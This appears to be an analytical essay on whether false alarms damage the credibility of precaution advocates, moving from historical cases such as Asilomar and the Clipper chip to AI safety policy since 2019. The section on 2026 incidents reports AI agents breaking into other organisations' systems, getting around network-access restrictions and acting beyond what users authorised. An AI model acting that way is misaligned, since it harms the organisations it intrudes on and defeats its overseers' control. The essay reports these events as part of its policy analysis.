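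The order of events only partly supports the view, held by many people in France, that mockery led the government to run down its mask stockpile. A government frightened by mockery might have been expected to cut the stockpile at once, but it was still large in 2011. Over the next two years officials decided that employers, including hospitals, should hold the closer-fitting masks for their own staff, and the state stopped replacing its own as they expired. Most of the surgical masks remained until 2018, when tests found that much of the stock was unfit for use. The government ordered only a small replacement, partly because it expected to be able to buy more masks quickly in an emergency.

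A comparison like Quiggin's also weakens the claim that ridicule explains the French shortage. The United States handed out most of its stock of medical masks during the 2009 pandemic and never properly rebuilt it, though it had no episode of ridicule like the one over Bachelot. Budgets, expiry dates and trust in Chinese factories were enough to cause a shortage there. In France, the ridicule probably made it easier to let the stockpile shrink, since no minister wanted to be the next one caught with a warehouse full of unused supplies, but nobody has managed to separate its effect from those of the other causes.

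Bachelot's own standing recovered completely after ten years, but only because a worse pandemic came, and her recovery didn't help the nurses. Advocates can't expect the same recovery if the danger they fear never arrives.

### The biologists' pause

In July 1974 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. They feared that a bacterium carrying, for instance, genes from a tumour virus might escape and infect people. The following February some 140 people, most of them biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed to resume most of the work under safety rules that required more secure laboratories for experiments that seemed riskier. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the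 research, turned these rules into formal guidelines in 1976.

The rules slowed research, required special laboratories and caused a good deal of irritation. They also drew the public into the argument, as some scientists had feared. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the more hazardous experiments at Harvard and MIT for several months. Members of Congress introduced bills that many biologists thought far too strict, but none passed.

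James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, signed the 1974 letter but soon regretted it and became the loudest critic of the rules. He said that scientists had raised an alarm without any evidence of danger and had burdened useful research. He seems to have been right about the danger. In one direct test, researchers put the DNA of a mouse virus into bacteria, gave the bacteria to mice, and found that the DNA was far less infectious in this form than the virus itself. NIH began to loosen the guidelines at the end of 1978, and by the early 1980s most experiments needed little more than ordinary laboratory care.

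Calling for these precautions hardly hurt the scientists' reputations. Berg won a Nobel Prize in 1980 for his work on recombinant DNA. David Baltimore, who had signed the letter and helped to organise the Asilomar conference, won one in 1975 and went on to lead two major research institutions. The clearest evidence of their credibility came forty years after the conference, in 2015, when both men joined a call to hold off on making inheritable changes to human genes. Baltimore chaired the international summit that followed. Many colleagues cited Asilomar as the model, when they could have ignored the two men for having raised a false alarm there.

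Prizes reward discoveries, and these scientists were already eminent before they warned anyone. An AI safety advocate with no such record might have fared worse. It also helped that the biologists had restricted their own work, so nobody could say they were making others bear the burden, and that they had asked for a short pause while they found out more. When the evidence came in, they helped dismantle the rules.

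### American controls on computing in the 1990s

The United States had limited exports of powerful computers since the Cold War, to keep them from foreign weapons programmes. By the 1990s regulators measured a computer's power in millions of theoretical operations per second, or MTOPS. Exporters needed permission to sell machines above 2,000 MTOPS to military buyers in a group of countries that included China and Russia, or above 7,000 MTOPS to civilian buyers there. In 1997, after American machines had reached a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory, Congress tightened the procedure and required a wait of about six months before any increase in the limits took effect.

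Ordinary chips overtook the lower limit within two years. Clinton announced an increase in July 1999, but the waiting period had not ended when Apple launched its Power Mac G4 at the end of August, so a desktop computer for designers and students counted as a supercomputer. Apple made a television advertisement showing the G4 surrounded by tanks, and boasted that the government had classified a personal computer as a weapon. The limits then rose repeatedly, and by early 2002 the limit was 190,000 MTOPS, 95 times the old one for military buyers.

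A fixed compute threshold could fail in the same way. The controls made the officials who wrote them look slow and gave Apple some free publicity, but it is hard to find an official whose career suffered. Nobody could show whether the limits had ever delayed a weapons programme, so they were never clearly shown to be needless. The episode didn't discredit the idea of limits either. People seem to have treated the outdated threshold as a reason to change it. The US government later adopted a new measure of performance and in 2022 imposed much stricter limits on AI chips.

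Resentment over the Clipper chip lasted much longer. In April 1993 the Clinton administration proposed a chip, designed by the National Security Agency, that would encrypt telephone calls but still allow police to decrypt them. Each chip had its own key, which the government would split in half between two separate agencies. The agencies would hand over the halves when investigators had legal authority for a wiretap. Officials feared that strong encryption would otherwise prevent police from monitoring criminals and terrorists.

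Civil liberties groups, cryptographers and much of the industry objected that the Clipper chip treated every customer as a suspect, and foreign buyers had no reason to want a phone the US government could tap. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found that a user could forge the block of data that identified the chip's key, and so keep the encryption while shutting the police out. Few people bought the devices, and by 1996 the plan had failed. When the FBI again asked for access to encrypted phones about twenty years later, some of the cryptographers who had fought Clipper argued against it, and Congress passed no law requiring that access. Edward Snowden's disclosures of mass surveillance in 2013 had also damaged trust, so Clipper can't fully explain why Congress refused.

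Nvidia revived the example of the Clipper chip in August 2025, when Congress was considering location tracking for exported chips and some commentators wanted a way to disable them remotely. In a company blog post, its chief security officer, David Reber, called Clipper the painful lesson of the 1990s and argued that any back door or kill switch built into a chip would give hackers and hostile governments a weakness to exploit.

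The comparison with Clipper fits some proposals better than others. Clipper gave officials access to private conversations, while a tracking device gives them only a chip's rough location. A meter that could stop a chip at a set limit comes much closer to what Reber described. The flaw Blaze found let users escape the government's control but did not let outsiders listen in, so it is better evidence that such controls are easy to evade than that they are dangerous. Nvidia's later decision to require its own location software for some customers suggests that the company objects less to tracking than to someone else controlling it. Still, Clipper, which hardly anyone used, was damaging a different proposal 32 years later.

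### What separated heavy losses from light ones

| Precaution | Who bore the cost | Harm apart from money | Could people tell it was needless? | Its advocates afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 2000 repairs | Organisations that chose to repair, and taxpayers | Little | Partly, from countries that did less | Thanked, or forgotten |
| Swine flu vaccinations, 1976 | Taxpayers and people the vaccine injured | Paralysis and some deaths | Yes, within a year | CDC director removed |
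| French flu purchases, 2009 | Taxpayers | Narcolepsy, recognised later | Largely, within months | Minister mocked, then vindicated |
| Recombinant DNA rules | Mostly the scientists themselves | Delayed research | Yes, from experiments | Honoured |
| Computer export limits | Manufacturers and foreign buyers | Lost sales | No | No visible penalty |
| Clipper chip | Taxpayers, and few others | Fear of surveillance | Never put to the test | The idea stayed discredited |

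The amount of money spent explains surprisingly little of the backlash. American organisations spent at least 200 times as much on Year 2000 repairs as the government did on swine flu vaccine, even after adjusting for inflation, yet it was the vaccine that contributed to an official losing his job. Injury to identifiable people seems to matter far more, because television could show a patient in a wheelchair but not the better uses there might have been for $100 billion.

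It also matters whether the people who bore the burden had made the decision themselves. A company that complained of overspending on its computers would have been criticising its own managers, and a biologist who resented the Asilomar rules was often complaining about friends. Apple and Nvidia had no such reason to keep quiet about limits imposed from Washington. Bachelot had spent public money under her own name, so the public was free to be angry and had one person to blame.

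Willingness to relax their precautions seems to have protected the biologists, and the lack of it seems to have hurt Sencer. He and Ford had presented the vaccinations as a single national commitment, so they had no smaller step to fall back on when the disease did not appear. The export limits were an intermediate case. Officials did raise them, but the required waiting period gave Apple time to make its advertisement.

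The six precautions differ in at least six ways, so comparing them can't isolate any one factor. The biologists had prestige, bore the burden of their precautions themselves, injured nobody and relaxed the rules, and any one of these might have been enough to preserve their credibility. A fairer test would take every precaution of a certain kind, such as all the vaccines that governments stockpiled over fifty years, and count how often their advocates lost influence when the disease didn't spread.

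Chip firms and their customers would bear much of the cost of compute controls without having chosen to, as Apple did in 1999. This is the closest resemblance to the earlier cases, and the most awkward for advocates. Compute controls would be unlikely to paralyse anyone, so advocates would probably avoid the worst of what happened to Sencer. They would have the biologists' protection only if AI developers asked for the limits on their own training runs, accepted the cost, and were believed when they later said that the limits could be lifted.

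## How the standing of AI safety advocates has changed since 2019

The record since 2019 offers a partial test of whether false alarms damage the credibility of AI safety advocates. In that time, a leading company has held back a model for fear of misuse, campaigners have proposed thresholds that now look far too low, and White House officials have declared the warnings wrong. The test is partial because no government has kept a strict compute control long enough for anyone to judge it needless. The federal reporting requirement lasted fifteen months, nobody enforced the AI Diffusion Rule, and officials justify the chip export limits by citing rivalry with China.

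### GPT-2 and the phrase people remember

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). It could write several coherent paragraphs on many subjects, but the company published only a much smaller version. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explained that people might use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others, or automate abuse, spam and phishing. The announcement didn't mention extinction or loss of control. The company called its decision an experiment, said it was "not sure that it is the right decision today", and acknowledged that other researchers could build the same thing. Critics remember GPT-2 as the model OpenAI called "too dangerous to release", but the announcement doesn't contain that phrase.

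Language researchers were mostly hostile from the start. A day after OpenAI announced GPT-2, Howard (2019) reported in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* that many of them thought the model was nothing special and that OpenAI was withholding it for publicity. They doubted the company's motive, though they could not yet have known whether its warning was false.

OpenAI then began a "staged release" of the model in May, which MIT Technology Review describes as a revision of the company's original position. In August OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* (2019) predicted that the problems of large models would grow over time. The full model followed in November. According to OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release*, people had rated the credibility of the medium-sized model's text at 6.07 out of 10, the next size up at 6.72 and the full model at 6.91, so the full model's text was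 only slightly more credible than that of the model before it. Extremism researchers had shown that they could train the model to write propaganda for four ideologies, but OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

The warning about GPT-2 was close to a false alarm for that model, but it was an early warning about language models in general, since machine-written rubbish and fakes became a common complaint once larger models arrived. Holding the model back kept researchers from using the full version for nine months and could only have delayed any harm. By 2024, anyone could train a comparable model for about $20, according to *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024).

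Jack Clark, who co-wrote the 2019 announcement and later co-founded Anthropic, drew a lesson from the episode that year. Willison quotes him comparing it to financial trading, where someone can be right about what will happen and still be unlikely to get the timing right. *GPT2, five years on* quotes Clark as saying he would rather support a few ideas that are good in any future than bet on "one specific future". He adds that proposals built around a risk tend to give a regulator a lot of power, which governments seldom give up. Clark also describes his views as partly a reaction to "overconfident statements" by others in AI policy, though he exempts MIRI, whose position he thinks rests on decades of thought.

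The early alarm therefore made at least one of the people behind it more cautious about what he asked for. There is less evidence that it made audiences stop listening. Clark and Dario Amodei, who both helped write the announcement, later co-founded a company whose warnings governments took seriously in 2023. But GPT-2 cost the public almost nothing, so we can't infer from it how people would react to an expensive mistake.

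### Thresholds below models already in use

In 2023 several groups proposed rules that would have covered models already in public use. The Center for AI Safety, which had organised the one-sentence statement on extinction, sent its proposed rules to the Commerce Department. They would have classed a system as powerful if it met any of several tests, including 10^23 FLOP of training compute, 80 billion parameters, or a score above 70% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects.

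A standard approximation shows how low the first figure was. Training a language model takes about

*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

Training a language model takes about 6*ND* FLOP, where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training text. GPT-3, from 2020, had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, which took about 3.2 × 10^23 FLOP. The largest version of Llama 2, which Meta made available for anyone to download in July 2023, had 70 billion parameters and was trained on two trillion tokens, which took about 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP. At their rated speed, 53 A100 chips could reach 10^23 FLOP in ten weeks.

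The Future Society's *Heavy is the Head that Wears the Crown* (2023) proposed three tiers of duties for the European Union's AI Act, with training compute as a proxy for a model's range of abilities until someone found a better measure. The Future Society expected the strictest tier, which started at 10^23 FLOP, to apply to about ten providers. Those providers would have to be able to withdraw a model after releasing it. A provider can't withdraw a model that other people have already copied, so critics read the proposal as a ban on open release.

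The Center for AI Policy (2023), a new lobbying group in Washington, wanted a federal authority to monitor hardware and license the development of frontier models. Its first definition of those models included anything trained on more than a trillion tokens. This covered even the smallest Llama 2 model, which has seven billion parameters and was trained with about 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP. A threshold of 10^23 FLOP would have excluded it. The group nevertheless said its proposals would not impede the vast majority of AI developers.

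Readers of the announcement objected at once. One found 3,276 models derived from or named after Llama 2 on a single website and asked whether the government would have to review them all. Another predicted that a regulator facing thousands of harmless models would either approve everything without looking or become a nuisance that everyone wanted to abolish. The group dropped the token test, reworded its claim about who would be affected, and promised to exempt existing open models. It also planned to ask for reports instead of licences in the lower tiers. But it defended the principle of a low threshold, saying it had deliberately set the line well before the point of catastrophe.

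One exchange under the announcement shows a loss of trust among people who took AI risk seriously. A long-standing member of the forum said that it had once included people who put the chance of doom at about 0.1% and still thought the problem worth their time. He felt that the new campaigners mentioned their policies' side effects only to play them down, and he now expected their proposals to "hide things from me". Another member, who thought doom much more likely, replied that he wanted to say what he believed and did not want to join an alliance whose members protect one another's reputations.

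When the first critic wrote his complaint, no law had passed and no forecast had failed. He objected to claims that anyone could check against figures already published. Campaigners had misjudged how much the controls would cost and who would pay, and they were wrong about this whether or not the disaster they feared happened. The argument that controls are worth having as insurance therefore doesn't answer his complaint.

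The low thresholds did not stop more powerful institutions from acting. President Biden's order of October 2023 set its main reporting threshold a thousand times higher, at 10^26 operations. In a letter to a federal advisory committee that month, the group's director saw a significant chance of serious danger from AI within three to ten years (Larsen, 2023), so critics can't call his forecast a failure before October 2033.

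### Why California's governor refused

SB 1047, a California bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, was the closest any American legislature came to a demanding safety law with a compute threshold. It would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write and follow safety plans. They would also have had to be able to turn off the models they controlled, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). Both houses passed the bill, but Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

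Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, criticised the bill's design but did not accuse anyone of raising a false alarm. He asked whether a rule should depend on the cost and computation behind a model or on its actual risks. He feared that a law aimed only at the largest models would give the public "a false sense of security", because small specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also complained that the bill put strict duties on the most basic uses of a large system while ignoring whether anyone was using AI in a high-risk setting. Heim and Koessler had described these weaknesses of compute thresholds, and the objection about small models is that the bill did too little. Newsom agreed with the bill's backers that California "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe", which *SB 1047 veto* calls a weighty concession.

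The bill's other opponents also objected mostly to the burden it would impose. The AI Alliance's *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047* called the requirements technically infeasible and said they would discourage innovation and hurt open development. Some opponents did dismiss the danger as fantasy. Wiener responded by telling KQED that people were already trying to cause the harms in question and that it was "not science fiction at all".

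The governor's stated reasons for the veto may not have been his real ones, and much of the industry had lobbied him, so his later conduct is better evidence. In September 2025 he signed another bill by Wiener, SB 53, which defines a frontier model by the same threshold of 10^26 operations. It requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but leaves out the heavier duties of the earlier bill. The threshold had evidently not been the main obstacle. The advocates lost in 2024 but could still win something a year later. After the veto, a co-sponsor quoted by the California State Senate claimed that the vetoed bill "inspired a national movement", which was at least partly true.

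### The "crying wolf problem"

At the New York Times' DealBook summit in late 2024, the technology columnist Kevin Roose, who was moderating a panel, said that AI safety advocates had a "crying wolf problem". He said people were starting to discount the advocates' predictions because "systems keep being released and keep not ending the world". Sarah Guo, an investor on the panel, said that people had once expected trains and electricity to end the world too.

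Roose was describing an audience that counts every harmless release as a false alarm, whether or not anyone had predicted disaster from that model. A sympathetic writer who thought the charge of false alarms was unfair publicly asked for examples of specific predictions of AI catastrophe that had failed, and received none that met her standard. Her search was weak, because fewer than 10,000 people saw the request and most of her followers agreed with her.

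In 2023, Jeffrey Ladish, who heads a nonprofit that demonstrates dangerous AI abilities to policymakers, urged the government to stop the release of Llama 2. According to a critic who collected such proposals, he thought the model more likely to cause over a billion dollars of damage than under a million. Meta released it, and nobody seems to have traced over a billion dollars of damage to it. The forecast was about misuse and financial damage rather than human extinction, but it was specific, it came with a request for government action, and it looks wrong.

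Advocates also disagree about what counts as exaggeration. A researcher complained that a post from a popular campaigning account had described his team's laboratory experiment as though a model had tried to escape in the real world. One reader looked up the post and thought it was a fair short summary, while another thought it was dishonest because it left out the experimental setup. If advocates can't agree on whether a message exaggerates, opponents will easily find examples of exaggeration.

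### The repeals of 2025

On 20 January 2025, his first day in office, President Trump revoked Biden's order on AI, which ended the duty to report large training runs. The Commerce Department had proposed a permanent version of the duty in September 2024 but never finalized it. In May 2025 the department announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. It said the rule would have stifled innovation, burdened companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by treating them as second-tier.

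None of these reasons depends on a warning that proved wrong. The Republican platform of July 2024 had already promised to repeal Biden's order, saying it hindered innovation and promoted left-wing ideas. Vice President Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. That is contempt for caution in general, which a perfect forecasting record would probably not have changed.

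David Sacks, the president's adviser on AI, and his colleague Sriram Krishnan made their claims in August, when GPT-5 disappointed many users. Sacks wrote that "Doomer narratives were wrong". According to Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario*, he argued that five American companies were competing closely and none was far ahead, that open models offered most of the ability of the best models at a fraction of the cost, and that AI systems still could not set their own objectives and needed people to prompt them and check their work. Krishnan objected to the idea that AGI was imminent, which he said had been "a distraction and harmful".

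The close race among five firms gave Sacks some evidence against one scenario advocates had described, in which a leading model improves itself so quickly that its owner leaves every rival behind. The race is much weaker evidence about whether developers can control what they build, and many advocates think a close race makes control harder because any company that slows down risks falling behind. Sacks himself acknowledged that the situation "could change".

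By the time the two men announced that the warnings had failed, the administration had already revoked the reporting duty, abandoned the Diffusion Rule and published its AI Action Plan. The disappointment over GPT-5 came after these decisions, so it can't have caused them, but it may have made them harder to reverse. In a comment from that autumn quoted by Obsolete, Daniel Kokotajlo said AI policy "seems to be getting worse".

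Other powerful people were taking warnings about AI more seriously. Geoffrey Hinton told Obsolete that the biggest change of recent years was that people who were "hard to dismiss", such as the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, now called AI dangerous. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. Many senators were thinking of child safety or states' rights, so the vote was not an endorsement of forecasts of catastrophe. But in September, the month after GPT-5's poor reception, Hawley and Blumenthal introduced their bill to test advanced systems for loss of control. Hawley, a Republican ally of the president, was evidently willing to endorse a fear that the White House had just declared refuted.

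### Incidents and pauses in 2026

In the summer of 2026, incidents at two AI companies provided some evidence of a different kind for the advocates' warnings. In July, OpenAI found that AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) it was testing had probably broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three real organisations during badly configured tests. Both companies paused some of their training. In September, OpenAI announced a wider pause after another agent got around restrictions on its network access. It later shelved the release of a new model that had not reliably kept to what its users authorised.

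The incidents were far from the catastrophe that advocates describe, since nobody died and the agents were working on tasks that people had set them. But they were also unlike the quiet decade that Sacks and other critics had in mind, because the companies had failed, on a small scale, to contain their systems.

That September Jacob Coxon, a junior researcher, resigned from Anthropic and said that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His former colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance of that happening within ten years at more than 10%. Hinton called the figure "not unreasonable" on British television. Prospect was puzzled by the uproar, because the philosopher Nick Bostrom had said much the same in 2014 and Stephen Hawking had done so repeatedly. If earlier warnings had used up the public's patience, an old warning from an unknown researcher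 should have drawn little attention.

The uproar is some evidence against a strong cry-wolf effect, but people also had more reason for alarm after a summer of incidents. According to Prospect, Coxon's words may have finally provoked a public already uneasy about AI's effects on daily life. Coxon also spoke as an insider who had given up his job. An outside advocate with the same opinion might have had a much smaller audience, as outside advocates had for years.

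Company heads then took up part of the advocates' case. Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* called for independent evaluators inside AI companies, industry-wide coordination on how fast to proceed, and international cooperation. Sam Altman and Elon Musk publicly agreed, while Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry had no need to slow down. President Trump had just said that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong, smart president. About two weeks later, he and the heads of six technology companies signed a legally non-binding White House accord on internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight.

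These events are weak evidence that the advocates regained credibility. The companies acted on what they had found in their own systems, and the president acted alongside them, so an official who had never trusted AI safety groups could have supported every step. Still, advocates had spent years working out what audits and incident reports should cover, and that work was available when others wanted it.

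### The charge returns

The accusation of crying wolf came back within weeks, this time from people who want AI regulated. In *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, written for Pull the Plug, a British campaign against the AI companies, Jones (2026) accuses the companies of "criti-hype", criticising their own products in a way that advertises how powerful they are. When a company announces a new danger, he can't tell whether the danger is real or the company is about to sell shares. When one asks for regulation, he suspects a plan to burden smaller rivals. He still thinks rogue AI attacking critical infrastructure is a serious risk, and he complains that hyperbole makes such risks harder to believe in.

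Writing in October, after the summer's break-ins, Jones groups loss of control with the fears that have not come to pass. So the incidents did not automatically make the people who had warned of them more credible, even to a reader who was ready to believe in rogue AI. Jones also lists warnings about extinction alongside failed promises, such as Bill Gates's in 2004 to end spam within two years, and Musk's date for a landing on Mars. Because he judges the whole industry by its boasts as well as its alarms, a safety researcher who works there can lose credibility over boasts that others made.

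The criticism in Prospect would apply even if safety advocates' forecasts had all been right. Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London, fears in the article that rules built around "a future fantasy" would distract from the companies' present power. The linguist Emily Bender complains in the same article that journalists treat people inside the industry as the only experts. On this view, extinction warnings do harm when people believe them. Advocates outside the companies could answer part of this criticism by saying who pays them and supporting rules on present harms, which would address Stilgoe's and Bender's concerns far more than better-calibrated probabilities would.

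### What polls can and can't show

Public opinion of AI has been much steadier than opinion in Washington. Pollsters have asked some questions more than once since the warnings of 2023. The table uses surveys by the Pew Research Center, YouGov, and Bentley University with Gallup in the United States, and by the Ada Lovelace and Alan Turing institutes in Britain.

| What people said | Earlier | Later |
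|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life (Pew) | 52% in 2023 | 50% in 2025 |
| Concerned that AI could end the human race (YouGov) | 46% in 2023 | 43% in 2025 |
| AI does more harm than good (Bentley-Gallup) | 40% in 2023 | 31% in 2025 |
| Trust businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly (Bentley-Gallup) | 21% in 2023 | 31% in 2025 |
| Laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI (Ada Lovelace and Turing) | 62% in 2022–23 | 72% in 2024–25 |

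Pew's figure had been 38% in December 2022, so most of the rise in concern came within a few months, as ChatGPT spread and the extinction statement appeared. The figure then barely changed over two years in which new models were released without catastrophe. Concern about extinction fell by three points. False alarms in the British forecasting experiment lowered bids by about 8%, and a proportional fall in concern about extinction would have taken it from 46% to about 42%. The polls are therefore consistent with a small cry-wolf effect, but they make a collapse of concern very unlikely.

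The Bentley-Gallup answers give the pessimists more support. As people got used to AI, fewer thought it did more harm than good, and the share who trusted businesses with it rose but stayed under a third. This roughly matches some advocates' fear that a technology people use every day without injury would come to seem safe. All the answers in the table predate the incidents of 2026.

Polls consistently find high public support for AI regulation. Jones cites an Ada Lovelace Institute finding that 89% of the British public want it. But people can want regulation because of fraud, job losses or stolen artwork and have no opinion about losing control of AI. Measuring the credibility of AI safety advocates would require repeated polls of how much people trust them, and these are hard to find. Trust in the advocates could fall while concern about AI held steady, and polls about regulation would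 not show it.

AI experts are more optimistic about AI than the public is. In Pew's 2024 surveys, 47% of experts were more excited than concerned about AI and 15% were more concerned than excited, while 51% of the public were more concerned. Yet 56% of the experts and 58% of the public worried more that the government would regulate AI too little than that it would go too far. Silicon Valley's opposition to SB 1047 was therefore a poor guide to what researchers in general thought of regulation.

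### Whose minds the charge changed

Few people who once supported controls seem to have turned against them because a warning failed, so there is little sign that the charge of crying wolf changed policy. Newsom vetoed a bill for other reasons and signed its successor. The forum member who lost trust in the campaigners did so over their candour. Clark's own early alarm over GPT-2 made him warier of confident bets, but he went on supporting lighter rules.

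The loudest accusers had mostly opposed AI safety advocates from the start. In April 2023, the Center for Data Innovation's *Biden Administration Should Avoid Pursuing Precautionary Rules for AI* said that many proposals to regulate AI rested on "the false premise that AI is fundamentally dangerous". That was a month before the extinction statement and more than two years before GPT-5, when hardly any forecasts were old enough to have failed. Sacks and Krishnan also had a similar outlook before GPT-5 prompted their accusations. Such opponents can use a failed forecast to support a position they already held.

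GPT-5's disappointing release could still have hurt advocates' standing with the undecided, who rarely explain themselves in public. If a legislator quietly stopped returning an advocate's calls in 2025, no veto message or poll would show it. The advocates who told Obsolete that people in power were pushing policy against them may have been noticing this loss of standing, or only the change of government. The release and the change of government happened within the same year, and there is no way to observe how advocates would have fared if Trump had lost the election and GPT-5 had still disappointed.

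The November rule on remote access to chips and the chip-tracking plan meant for the defence bill, the compute controls that made progress afterwards, are both aimed mainly at China, so a member of Congress can vote for chip tracking without believing that AI could ever escape control. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, requires the developers of the largest models to publish safety plans and report incidents, much as California does.
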